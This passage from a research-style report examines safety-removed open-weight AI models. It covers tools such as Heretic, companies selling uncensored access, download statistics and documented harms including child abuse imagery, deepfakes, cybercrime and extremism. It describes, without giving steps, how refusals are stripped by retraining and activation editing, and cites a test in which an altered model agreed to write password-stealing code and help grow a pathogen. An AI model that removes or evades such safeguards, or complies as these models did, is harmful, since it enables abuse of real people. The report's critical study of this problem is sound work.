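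Other things changed in the same months. Better models were available to alter, and the Chinese share of new repositories peaked in the second quarter of 2025, just before the number of applications began to rise quickly. This was also a change in supply, but in the models' quality rather than their number. AI coding assistants made it quicker to write small applications of any kind. To separate these causes, someone would have to compare this growth with the growth in applications built on ordinary open-weight models over the same period, which 10a Labs does not do. If those applications multiplied just as fast, the growth would have little to do with altered models in particular.

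The 43% figure is hard to interpret without the same baseline. Ollama is a popular way to run any model at home, so many of these notes would mention it even if programmers chose altered models for reasons unrelated to Ollama. Some notes may also list it as one option among several.

The data also end too soon to rule out an effect of supply. They stop about four months after Heretic appeared, and a programmer may take longer than that to find a new model, build something on it and publish it. The evidence fits a more modest version of the claim, that an altered model must be easy to download before many programmers will use it. We don't yet know whether the large increase in new originals later led to more applications.

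### "Explicitly malicious" and "ambiguous" applications

10a Labs sorted the applications into two classes by apparent purpose. It labelled 411 (25%) "explicitly malicious", meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It labelled the other 1,232 (75%) "ambiguous", meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

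The scheme has no class for harmless applications, so even a program that uses an altered model to summarise case files for a criminal court would be classed as ambiguous at best. The 75% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many of these applications pose any danger. 10a Labs argues that the applications' makers left out the safeguards on purpose. This is probably true of most of the makers, but people have lawful reasons to do that.

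The malicious class is also broader than its name. Companies pay security specialists to find weak points by attacking their systems, and the tools for this can look much like tools for crime. The last part of the definition is wider still, since it might include erotic fiction that an ordinary model would decline to write. 10a Labs counts 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 dedicated malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would have to be something else.

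One programmer published two applications, a hacking assistant and a malware generator, whose names leave little doubt about their purpose. Both run on an altered model from a family that is very common in Ollama's registry, and the programmer didn't need to alter it further. According to 10a Labs, the harmful purpose of such applications comes from the instructions, connected tools and interface that their makers add.

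The classes describe what each application seems to be for. An AI classifier assigned them in a single pass, and no human checked the results. The classes can't show whether anyone used a malicious application, whether it worked, or whether anyone used an ambiguous one for crime.

### Companies that sell altered models

Hobbyists made most of the models and applications described so far, but companies also sell access to safety-removed models. One of the largest is Venice.ai, which Erik Voorhees and Jesse Proudman founded in 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), it offers more than 200 open and proprietary models and earns money from subscriptions, from programmers who pay for access and from a cryptocurrency that reserves computing capacity. In July 2026 investors valued it at $1 billion. Only some of its models are altered,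 so neither the valuation nor its 3.5 million registered users measures demand for the altered models.

Venice also commissioned its own altered model from an established producer, who modified a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model using both retraining and activation editing. Venice reports a refusal rate of 2.2% for the result. 10a Labs traced the model's spread and found that community repackagers, including the largest ones on Hugging Face, had made 73 compressed copies. It also found 77 GitHub repositories that use either this model or Venice's paid API. Venice sells another model whose safeguards someone removed with Heretic. Venice's cheapest uncensored text model cost $0.20 per million input tokens, so price would stop very few people.

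Venice says it keeps no record of prompts and stores conversations on the user's device. It presents this as protection against leaks, subpoenas and surveillance. According to SiliconANGLE, the company accepts that its lighter restrictions raise questions about misuse and says it has some safeguards against illegal activity.

Abliteration, a Palo Alto company founded in 2025, sells little besides access to models with their safeguards removed. Its service was on sale by January 2026, when its founder introduced it on Product Hunt, a site for new products, in a listing titled *abliteration.ai*. The founder complained that ordinary providers refuse requests unpredictably, so the same request may succeed with one model and fail with another. A customer whose software already works with OpenAI's service can switch by changing the address the software sends requests to.

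Abliteration drew wider attention in September 2026, after launching a model on 31 August based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company used a form of activation editing and advertised the model for offensive cybersecurity work that other models refuse. The company makes the usual claim that the edit leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. In October it added a cheaper model based on one from DeepSeek. Wright's *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (2026) describes a TechCrunch test, published in September, in which the company's AI agreed to write password-stealing code and to help grow a dangerous pathogen.

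Abliteration's page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, lists security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors as intended customers. Customers can choose to pay for a control layer and write their own rules for when it allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates a request. The company itself sets two limits, on text about self-harm and on sexual content involving children.

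The startup Abliteration doesn't publish the altered weights of its GLM-5.3 model, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The weights stay on the company's servers, so repackagers can't copy them, though other people have published altered versions of GLM-5.3. Selling access also lets customers use models too large for them to run at home.

A seller that hosts a model regains the controls that a developer loses by publishing the weights, but Abliteration makes little use of them. By default it stores operational data such as times and token counts, but not prompts or answers, and it requires no standard identity check. The company argues that such checks are a poor way to tell legitimate customers from abusive ones. Without stored prompts, though, it would have little evidence if it later had to investigate what an abusive customer had done.

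## How widely they are used

Writers often confuse four measures of how widely safety-removed models are used: repositories, downloads, installations and users. A repository is a page on a hub where someone has uploaded a model. A download is a request for a file on that page. An installation is a copy of the model on a machine that can run it. The number of users can differ from the number of installations, because one person may have several installations or share one with thousands of others. Researchers have counted repositories and downloads on Hugging Face in some detail, but they have only partial evidence about installations, and nobody has a credible count of users.

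### What a download count records

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files on its servers as a download, even a request that only asks for a file's details without fetching it. For most models, it counts requests for one small settings file, so a model split over many files still counts once. For models in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp runs, it counts requests for every GGUF file because each one usually holds a complete model.

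If someone copies a whole repository that offers one model in 12 compressed sizes, Hugging Face records 12 downloads. If the same person then runs the model for a week on a rented cloud machine that starts empty each morning, the count rises by seven to 19, though they may have used the model for only a few hours.

Automated systems also add many downloads. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, an inference engine whose automatic tests keep downloading a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. Using Hugging Face's internal records, they could count at most one download per user, per model, per day. The public counts that other researchers rely on have no such limit. Lambert and Brand warn that bots and test systems inflate the figures for small models in particular.

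Other gaps make the download counts too low. Hugging Face gave no figure for 837 repositories, nearly one in ten of those in Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Neither Sokhansanj nor Lin and colleagues counted downloads from Ollama's registry or from sites that copy models from Hugging Face, such as OpenCSG and ModelScope.

A single download can also serve many users. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play application with more than 14,000 active users that offered two altered models under new names, and its operator needed to download each model only once. The number of downloads may be far above or far below the number of users, and the public figures don't show which.

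### Four counts of repositories

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" in models' names, tags and descriptions, then kept the models that generate text, which left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. Some of the search words, such as "unlock" and "freed", can appear for unrelated reasons, and Sokhansanj tested only 20 of the models. False matches could be common, since 10a Labs discarded 30% of its own search results. A keyword search also misses any altered model whose maker described it in neutral terms.

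Lin and colleagues tried to solve this problem by looking at what each model was built from. They started with 17,104 candidate models on Hugging Face. Most came from searches for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). The rest came from a directory of uncensored models, a set of web applications, and searches for well-known model names. They also collected 1,309 datasets linked to these models' training.

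They then built a graph with an arrow from each model or dataset to anything made from it by retraining, merging, compressing or editing. As training examples, they labelled 2,436 models and 171 datasets as censored or uncensored, based mainly on their descriptions.

A program called a graph attention network extended these labels to the other points. It began by turning each point's description and list of parents into a long list of numbers, *h*. It then calculated a new list for each point *v* from those of its neighbours *u*:

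*h*′(*v*) = Σ α(*v*,*u*) · *W* · *h*(*u*)

Here the program learns both *W*, a table of numbers, and α(*v*,*u*), a weight for how much neighbour *u* should influence the result. The weights for each point add up to 1. A final step converts *h*′ into a probability that the model is uncensored. The program can therefore label an uncensored model correctly even when the model's description doesn't show that it is uncensored, if its parent has no refusals and its training data is full of harmful answers.

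This method classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 85% for a language model that read the descriptions. Keyword matching was less accurate than either. The program classed 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored. Lin and colleagues ran 84 of these and judged them all to be uncensored.

The accuracy figure probably makes the task look easier than it is. Lin and colleagues took their censored examples from companies and other official organisations, and their uncensored ones from a directory and from pages tagged "uncensored", so the program may have partly learned to tell a company's description from a hobbyist's. The method also can't find models that the first searches missed. About nine in ten candidates came from the searches for uncensored models, so tracing parents mostly helped to sort those results. About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies.

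Two later counts rely on labels alone. The one in WYSU's NPR report was ten times the figure for 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

| Source | Repositories | Date | How the models were found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Searches, then tracing parent models and datasets |
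| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | September 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions |
| WYSU | over 6,000 | May 2026 | "Abliterated" label |
| Stokel-Walker | over 6,500 | July 2026 | Three tags |

The later counts are lower than the earlier ones even though producers were publishing more models than ever, probably because the counting methods differ. Tags are optional, and the label "abliterated" leaves out most models altered by retraining. Only the NPR comparison appears to use one method at two dates, so it is the best evidence of growth in the table. But part of the tenfold rise it shows may come from wider use of the term "abliterated", which was new in 2024.

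### From repositories to downloads

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model. Across 11,598 models, that comes to about 179 million downloads, but this total does not measure demand for models without safeguards.

Almost 20 million of those downloads, or 11%, are of Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had refusals to remove. The ten most downloaded models account for about 85 million. Seven of the ten are original releases from Mistral or from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and make up 73 million, or 40% of the total. Excluding these seven leaves about 107 million downloads and lowers the average to roughly 9,200 per model.

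The four EleutherAI models alone had 30 million downloads. They date from 2021, and Longpre and colleagues found that outdated software inflates the raw download counts of models from before 2023 by loading them repeatedly. One of the four has a count of 5.7 million, although it has only 125 million parameters and is far too small to be much use as a chatbot.

Even the lower average is a poor guide to how often a typical model is downloaded, because a few very popular models raise it. Only 7.9% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so more than nine in ten fell below the reported average of 15,461.

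Sokhansanj's total is much smaller, at 43.1 million downloads, or about 5,500 for each repository with a download count. AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* reports the Heretic developer's count of 13 million downloads for models made with the tool. Divided among the 3,500 models that the developer mentioned to the Financial Times, that is about 3,700 downloads per model.

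| Group of models | Downloads | Repositories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, all models | 179 million | 11,598 | 15,461 |
| The same, without seven original releases | 107 million | 11,591 | about 9,200 |
| Sokhansanj, repositories with a count | 43.1 million | 7,771 | about 5,500 |
| Heretic, developer's figures | 13 million | 3,500 | about 3,700 |

Heretic's figures are the least reliable of these because they come from someone with an interest in the tool's success, and because the two numbers may not cover the same models or the same date. The download count leaves out models from an unnamed competitor that, according to the developer, was using a plagiarised version of the tool. Most of the Heretic models had been available for only a few months, while some in the other two studies had been available for years, so the low average doesn't show that Heretic models are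 less popular.

The totals from Lin and colleagues and from Sokhansanj shouldn't be added together, since both describe Hugging Face in the summer of 2025 and must include many of the same models. Neither total includes downloads of Heretic, which appeared after both studies had finished collecting data.

Five accounts provide over 60% of downloads, according to the results in Sokhansanj's paper. The abstract has "the top 5%" of providers instead of five accounts, but 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be 65, and the top 20 alone have 85.8%. The largest account, with 21.5%, is the same automated repackager that 10a Labs found at the top of its list, so many people get their copy from someone who had no part in removing the safeguards.

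### Compressed or full-size files

Sokhansanj found GGUF files in 4,609 of the repositories, or 53.5%. This suggests that people intend to run the models at home, which is what the format is for. Yet repositories marked as quantised received only 10.1% of downloads. Sokhansanj concludes that users prefer full-precision models of about 8 billion parameters and that most compressed copies go largely unused.

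Full-size files might get more downloads because people who want to retrain or merge a model are better off starting with an uncompressed version, and repackagers need one to make their copies. Companies that rent out models on powerful servers may also not need compression.

The figures are inconsistent. A 10.1% share is about 4.3 million downloads for all quantised repositories combined. The largest account had more than 9.2 million, and all seven of its models in Sokhansanj's compliance test were GGUF files. If most of its other uploads are also quantised, it had twice as many downloads as the study reports for all quantised models on the site.

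The likely cause of the mismatch is how Sokhansanj labelled the files. Sokhansanj put a repository in the full-precision group if its name and tags gave no clear sign of quantisation, and did not open the files to check. A page that offers the same model at several levels of compression may have no single label for the number of bits. Sokhansanj warns that these trends are only indicative, and the mismatch is too large for them to show which kind of file people download most.

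### Exposed Ollama hosts

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Some owners change this, on purpose or by mistake, which lets strangers reach the model over the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study conducted with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 hosts exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days.

Far fewer hosts were running at any one time than the scans found in total. The scans found 36% of them only once. Another 13% appeared more than 100 times each and produced about three quarters of all sightings. SentinelLABS describes a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts.

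At least 201 hosts, about 1 in 870, had standard system prompts that contained instructions to ignore the model's safeguards. These hosts may have been running ordinary models, so this figure isn't the share of hosts that ran models with their safeguards removed.

The figure of 201 is also a minimum. The researchers could read a prompt only if it appeared in the host's replies, and they were looking for standard templates. They would miss owners who wrote their own instructions, or whose chat program sent the instructions with each message. The owner of a model with its safeguards removed also has little need for such a prompt. SentinelLABS doesn't say how many hosts offered altered models, but its records might contain the answer, because the scans recorded which models the hosts held.

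Exposed hosts are not a representative sample of Ollama users, so the ratio of 1 in 870 can't be applied to all of them. Most users have no reason to open their machine to the internet, and those who run a model at home for privacy have good reason to avoid it. About a third of the hosts were on the networks of the largest cloud companies. The figure of 175,108 is also not an estimate of the number of Ollama users, because one host may serve a whole office, while a home computer whose internet address changes could appear as several hosts. The scan also missed everyone who uses LM Studio or runs llama.cpp directly.

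Of the compression levels the scan recorded, 72% were 4-bit formats and 19% were 16-bit. These figures cover models of every kind and only one tool, but they are some evidence against the idea that home users mostly avoid compressed files.

### Compared with all open models

Safety-removed models account for a small share of open-model downloads. Sokhansanj points out that all the repositories in the study together had 43.1 million downloads, close to the 38.4 million of a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

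Lambert and Brand put downloads of the Qwen and Llama families at about 325 million and 324 million in September 2025. Sokhansanj's total from the same month is less than 7% of the two combined. Both studies use Hugging Face's public counts, although Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the older part of their data.

Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads of all kinds of model between June 2020 and August 2025. Sokhansanj's total would be about 2% of that, and the 107 million left over from Lin and colleagues' figures would be about 5%. Both percentages are rough. They may be too high because Longpre and colleagues removed repeat downloads from the same day and the other two studies didn't, or too low because those two studies may have missed some altered models. Longpre and colleagues also included image and speech models, so the share among language models alone would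 be higher. A few per cent is a reasonable estimate for the middle of 2025.

More recent figures are harder to compare. Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 leading open language models, whose combined downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Elsewhere they give a total of over 3 billion without explaining the difference. Heretic's 13 million downloads would be about 0.6% of the 2.04 billion. In February 2026 alone, people and automated systems downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, nearly 12 times Heretic's total.

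The number of safety-removed models has grown quickly, but so has the use of ordinary open models, so the safety-removed models' share of downloads could have risen or fallen since 2025. Finding out would require a new download total for all safety-removed models, and nobody appears to have published one since Sokhansanj's.

Even a small share could involve many people. If the average user accounted for 10 of the downloads Sokhansanj counted, there would be about 4.3 million users. If the average were 100, because of automated systems and repeat downloads, there would be about 430,000. Both averages are illustrative, and the available data can't rule out either.

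### What people want them for

No published survey appears to have asked people why they use safety-removed models. The NPR report offers only anecdotes, including those of several users of the social network X who said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography.

The tags that makers attach to their models provide some indirect evidence. Lin and colleagues sorted the tags on their 11,598 models into ten groups and searched each model's page for them. A manual check of 100 models found the method 93% accurate. The table shows seven of the groups, and a model can belong to more than one.

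| Purpose given by the maker | Models | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |

Makers mention sex and fiction much more often than hacking. But this comparison counts repositories, so a model that nobody uses counts as much as one with a million downloads, and a popular original may be counted many times through its compressed copies. The largest group, "general uncensored", also has the vaguest label, since someone who downloads such a model might want frank medical answers or help with a fraud.

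Surveys of the general public show only that some of these interests are common. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 14% of regular users said they used language models for role-play at least occasionally, and 31% had turned to them for personal or emotional support. Men were more likely than women to role-play, and every type of use became less common with age. The survey wasn't about altered models, and many of these people may be satisfied with ordinary chatbots. To survey people who use safety-removed models, researchers would first have to find them, and those who chose offline software for its privacy may be the least willing to answer.

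## Harms on record

Charities, researchers and journalists have documented serious harm involving AI, but they rarely identify the model used. The link to a model with its safeguards removed is firm only if someone identified the model and its producer had deliberately removed its refusals. Some records show only that people used open-weight models, which may or may not have been altered. Many others show only that AI was involved, because the pictures or text could equally have come from a closed commercial service.

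Counts of sexual abuse images are the best evidence of harm to real people, but they give little indication of which models people used. The best evidence about particular models comes from studies of applications and forum posts. These studies seldom identify a victim, so even a firm link to a model doesn't mean that anyone was harmed through its use.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. The IWF (2026) announced in October that its analysts had found more AI-generated images of such abuse in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 for those six months and 4,512 for 2025. Analysts were therefore finding these images at about 2.8 times the 2025 rate.

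An earlier IWF total for 2025, published in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), was 8,029 images and videos, 14% more than the year before. That is about 3,500 higher than the October figures, which cover only still images according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), so most of the difference is probably video.

These totals count what analysts found, which may be a small part of what people made. A rise could come partly from better searching, or from a few large collections found in one period. However, reports from children rose over the same months, and those don't depend on how hard analysts search.

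Young people in the UK can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a confidential service that the IWF runs with the children's helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports about images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) describes such images as made with AI or other digital manipulation. The reports are strong evidence of harm to identifiable children, but some of the images may have been made without AI.

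None of these figures is broken down by the software used to make the images. The headline of the IWF's March release mentions "uncensored" tools, but the 14% rise is in the number of images and videos made with any tool.

One clue makes open-weight models a likely source of some of the images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the makers of many of the images used advanced models on powerful computers and followed elaborate processes that may take months to learn. This fits software that people install and adjust themselves better than it fits an app that produces a picture at the press of a button. But the IWF doesn't report how many of the images were made with software run at home, and people can also rent powerful hardware. WYSU reports that people have also made fake abuse images of children with popular chatbots that had their safeguards in place.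 The evidence therefore links the images to AI in general rather than to open-weight models specifically.

### Why image models run at home were an early route

Home users had a capable image generator before they had a capable language model. Stable Diffusion, a family of image models from Stability AI, became available for download in 2022, while llama.cpp appeared in March 2023.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) explain in *Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study, that sexual images of real people are harder to make with a closed service because the operator can filter the output. On a home computer, the user decides whether any filter runs, so filters often have little effect on open image models.

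Safeguards were also easier to remove from image models than from chat models, whose refusals are in the weights. If an image model's only safeguard is a separate filter, a user can leave out the filter and run the published model unchanged.

With a little further training, an image model can also learn a particular person's appearance. The result is usually an adapter, a small add-on file of the kind people also use to share changes to language models. Hawkins and colleagues found that an ordinary home computer with a good graphics card was enough for this training. Anyone who downloads the adapter can then produce any number of pictures of that person.

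Abusers also benefit because anyone can see at a glance whether a picture looks like its subject. Someone who follows a language model's instructions may not discover errors in them until the attempt fails.

These adapters add a person's likeness to an open-weight model and may leave any trained refusals intact, so they don't count as safety-removed models. Evidence about them is still relevant, because their makers publish through the same sort of hubs and their users run the files on the same sort of computers.

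### Non-consensual deepfakes

Hawkins and colleagues counted openly shared deepfake models, mainly on Civitai, a hub for image models where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". A first check showed that models with this tag were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, so the researchers counted all of them. They found almost 35,000, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 downloads each. Hugging Face has hosted such models too, as Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports.

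The people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of 2,000 deepfake models examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that any of them had consented. Uploads accelerated after August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open image model.

Every item in the count is a variant of a downloadable model, so the link to open-weight models is firm. How people used the models is less certain. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and judged whether a model's maker intended sexual use from words in its name, tags and description. Some downloads will have led to harmless images or to none. But Civitai forbids sexually explicit images of identifiable people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid words that reveal this intent.

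The count also misses models that people exchange privately. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues studied forums where makers of synthetic non-consensual intimate images trade resources, strategies and finished pictures (*Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, 2026). Technically skilled makers gravitate towards particular communities, so people who need a model to run at home may get it there without visiting a public hub.

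*Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments across the European Union. It found that 138 women and nine men had been depicted in deepfake pornography or otherwise associated with it, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. Women were still 33 times as likely as men to be affected after adjustment for age, migration background, prominence, political leaning and national law.

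Shultz writes that people often produce such images with downloaded tools. The audit can't show how often, because it began with material already online and didn't trace it back to the software. It also found pages that put politicians' photographs and biographies beside links to "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images from ordinary photographs and don't require users to run a model on their own computers.

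OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to nudify apps, which make fake nude or sexualised images of real people, between December 2025 and March 2026. Some of these apps may run open-weight models on their own servers, but the figure isn't broken down by type of model. Grok, xAI's closed chatbot, has also generated such images.

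#### The July 2026 investigation of Hugging Face

*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an investigation by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined Spaces, the section of Hugging Face where people offer working applications. The researchers identified the models behind the Spaces that the site ranked most relevant in its image-editing category on 25 June 2026. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her. Seven of the top nine complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

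AI Forensics also created its own Spaces to see what visitors would ask for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual. In 83% of the sexual requests, or about 61% of all requests, visitors sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95% of cases. AI Forensics also found that nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor, according to a letter to Hugging Face on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

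This is unusually direct evidence of intent, because the researchers saw the requests themselves and didn't have to infer them from tags. It doesn't show how people use models at home, because the requests went to Spaces, which run in the cloud, as Moon (2026) explains in *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes*. That is also why AI Forensics could observe the requests. The test also doesn't establish that anyone had removed safeguards from the seven models, since an image model that never had any would have complied as well. The results therefore apply to models available through an open hub, and people who prefer to work offline may ask for different things.

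### Cybercrime and fraud

Lin and colleagues come closest to linking models whose safeguards have been removed with criminal services. They tried to identify the models behind the 188 websites in their sample from the sites' settings pages, users' discussions and the traffic between browser and server. They succeeded for 65 sites, 52 of which used at least one uncensored model.

They also searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 repositories and agreed that 229 applications used such a model. The table shows the services these applications offered, and one application may offer several.

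| Service | Websites (52) | GitHub applications (229) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play | 37 | 11 |
| Sexual storytelling | 8 | 3 |
| Hacking help or malicious code | 10 | 0 |
| At least one of these | 43 | 14 |

Lin and colleagues call all three services malicious. By that definition, 43 of the 52 websites were malicious, but most qualified only because they offered erotic text, which is legal in many countries when it involves adults. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, though some of their customers may have been professional security testers.

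The GitHub applications look even less dangerous. Lin and colleagues judged most of them to be benign programs for private use, such as document processors and voice assistants. They judged only 14 (6%) to be malicious, and none of those were for hacking. 10a Labs, using different definitions and an AI classifier, classified 25% of its later, larger collection as malicious.

The word "uncensored" is also used for some models that have not had safeguards removed. The most common model, used by 18 of the websites, specialises in sexual role-play and storytelling, and such models don't always count as safety-removed. One of the 14 malicious GitHub programs imitates Adolf Hitler. Its maker took a small base model, which had no refusals to remove, and trained it on Hitler's speeches and writings. It responded to nearly all of 192 hateful prompts, while two ordinary models refused more than 90%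 of them.

About 71% of the websites also offered closed models or ordinary open-weight ones alongside the uncensored ones, so knowing which models a site offers isn't enough to tell which one produced a particular text.

The role-play application with more than 14,000 active users, which offered two altered models under new names, has reportedly hosted prompts for role-play involving child sexual abuse. Its operator forbids these prompts and has begun removing them, but some users have tried to get around the rules. Users of at least 183 accounts said they had paid for membership. The two altered models have been firmly identified, but paying members could also choose GPT-4 or DeepSeek R1, so the link between the altered models and the abusive role-play is probable but not established.

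#### Underground forums

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums for keywords from the names of uncensored models, and narrowed 16,106 listings to 32 that concerned these models. Twenty of the 32 promoted applications. Some of these were services similar to WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, and their sellers said they ran on GPT-J-6B, a base model from EleutherAI. Sellers' claims about which model a product uses are weak evidence, and even if these were true, a base model would not count as a model with its safeguards removed.

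In the other 12 listings, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the paid criminal chatbots from freely available models, several of which had "uncensored" in their names. These posts show that some people on criminal forums knew about safety-removed models, recommended them and helped others run them at home, but not how many readers followed the advice or whether those who did went on to defraud or attack anyone.

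WYSU describes a more recent exchange, which researchers at the security company Alice found on a cybercrime forum. One user wanted to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic, the tool that automates the removal of safeguards. There is no record of whether the first user took the advice.

#### Police, incident responders and the National Cyber Security Centre

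Reports of actual attacks give stronger evidence of harm but less detail about the model used. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

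Price seems to have been the attraction, and that account does not single out altered models. Attackers may not need them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested the developer's own version of Kimi K3, with its safety training intact. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. The NCSC's statement is therefore good evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but it does not show how often they use ones with their safeguards removed.

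The police and incident responders, the specialists whom companies call in after an attack, could provide evidence linking a model with its safeguards removed to a particular offence. Neither group appears to have published a case that identifies such a model as the tool an offender used.

### Violent extremism

The clearest reference to the use of an altered model for terrorism is a single message in a pro-ISIS chat room, in which a user claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that studies terrorism, found the message, and WYSU presents it as one of several anecdotes.

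The user's word "uncensored" suggests a model with its safeguards removed, but websites and models that never had refusals are also marketed that way. The message doesn't show which model the user had, whether it ran at home, whether its answer was correct or whether the conversation took place. People in such chat rooms have reasons to exaggerate. If the claim is true, the user tried to prepare violence with a model's help, which is serious even if no attack followed.

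Tech Against Terrorism has collected many more cases, but their link to altered models is weaker. By July 2026 its incident tracker had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The use of AI in these attacks could range from a minor question to detailed planning, so the total is not a count of deaths that AI caused.

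Tech Against Terrorism does not report how many of the 30 cases involved models with their safeguards removed. Ordinary chatbots probably account for at least some of the cases, since people have used popular ones to plan mass violence. Based on the published totals, models without safeguards could account for none of the cases or a substantial part of them.

Some researchers worry more about altered models encouraging violence than about the information they provide. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some altered models respond to violent plans with cheerful enthusiasm, which might push an isolated person further. The evidence comes from demonstrations, not from a known attack. Encouragement would be difficult to document in a real attack because it may leave no trace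 outside the conversation, whereas instructions may show up in what an attacker buys or builds.

### Why local use leaves few records

The operator of a closed chatbot can keep logs, which police can request after a crime. When a model runs on the user's own computer, no one else has such logs. The hub that hosted the model may have a record of the download, but not of what the user asked the model or whether they shared the file.

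Investigators can seldom tell from the output that someone used an altered model. A fraudulent email reads much the same whether its author used an altered model, an ordinary chatbot or no AI. The most useful evidence is on the user's computer, where an examiner may find the model file and perhaps saved conversations, but the police must first suspect the owner of something and seize the machine.

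Most of the evidence about these harms became public because something left a user's computer or because a model was running on someone else's computer. The table shows how each piece of evidence became public and the closest link it supports to a type of model.

| Evidence | How it came to light | Closest link it supports |
|---|---|---|
| IWF image counts | Analysts found the images online | AI in general |
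| Reports to Report Remove | Children saw images of themselves | AI or other digital editing |
| Models counted by Hawkins and colleagues | Makers published them on hubs | Open-weight models |
| Requests monitored by AI Forensics | Visitors used the researchers' own hosted tools | AI in general |
| Websites studied by Lin and colleagues | Sites and their users revealed the models | Uncensored models, some of them safety-removed |
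| Attacks reported by the NCSC | Attackers targeted other people's systems | Open-weight models, among others |
| Pro-ISIS chat room | A user described it to others | Safety-removed model, on the user's word alone |
| Tech Against Terrorism's tracker | Plots and attacks became known | AI in general |

Investigators are therefore more likely to identify a hosted service than a model run at home. If ChatGPT appeared often in a list of solved crimes and altered models rarely did, the list by itself would not show whether criminals preferred ChatGPT or its records were easier to obtain.

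Arrests and trials usually become public months or years after the alleged conduct. Heretic appeared only in autumn 2025, so even if people used it for crime immediately, many of the resulting cases would not yet have reached court.

A simple calculation shows how little can follow from the lack of confirmed cases. Let *d* be the chance that investigators identify the model and publish the fact when someone has used a safety-removed model to cause harm. If there have been *N* such cases, and each is independent of the others, the chance that none has become known is:

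(1 − *d*)^*N*

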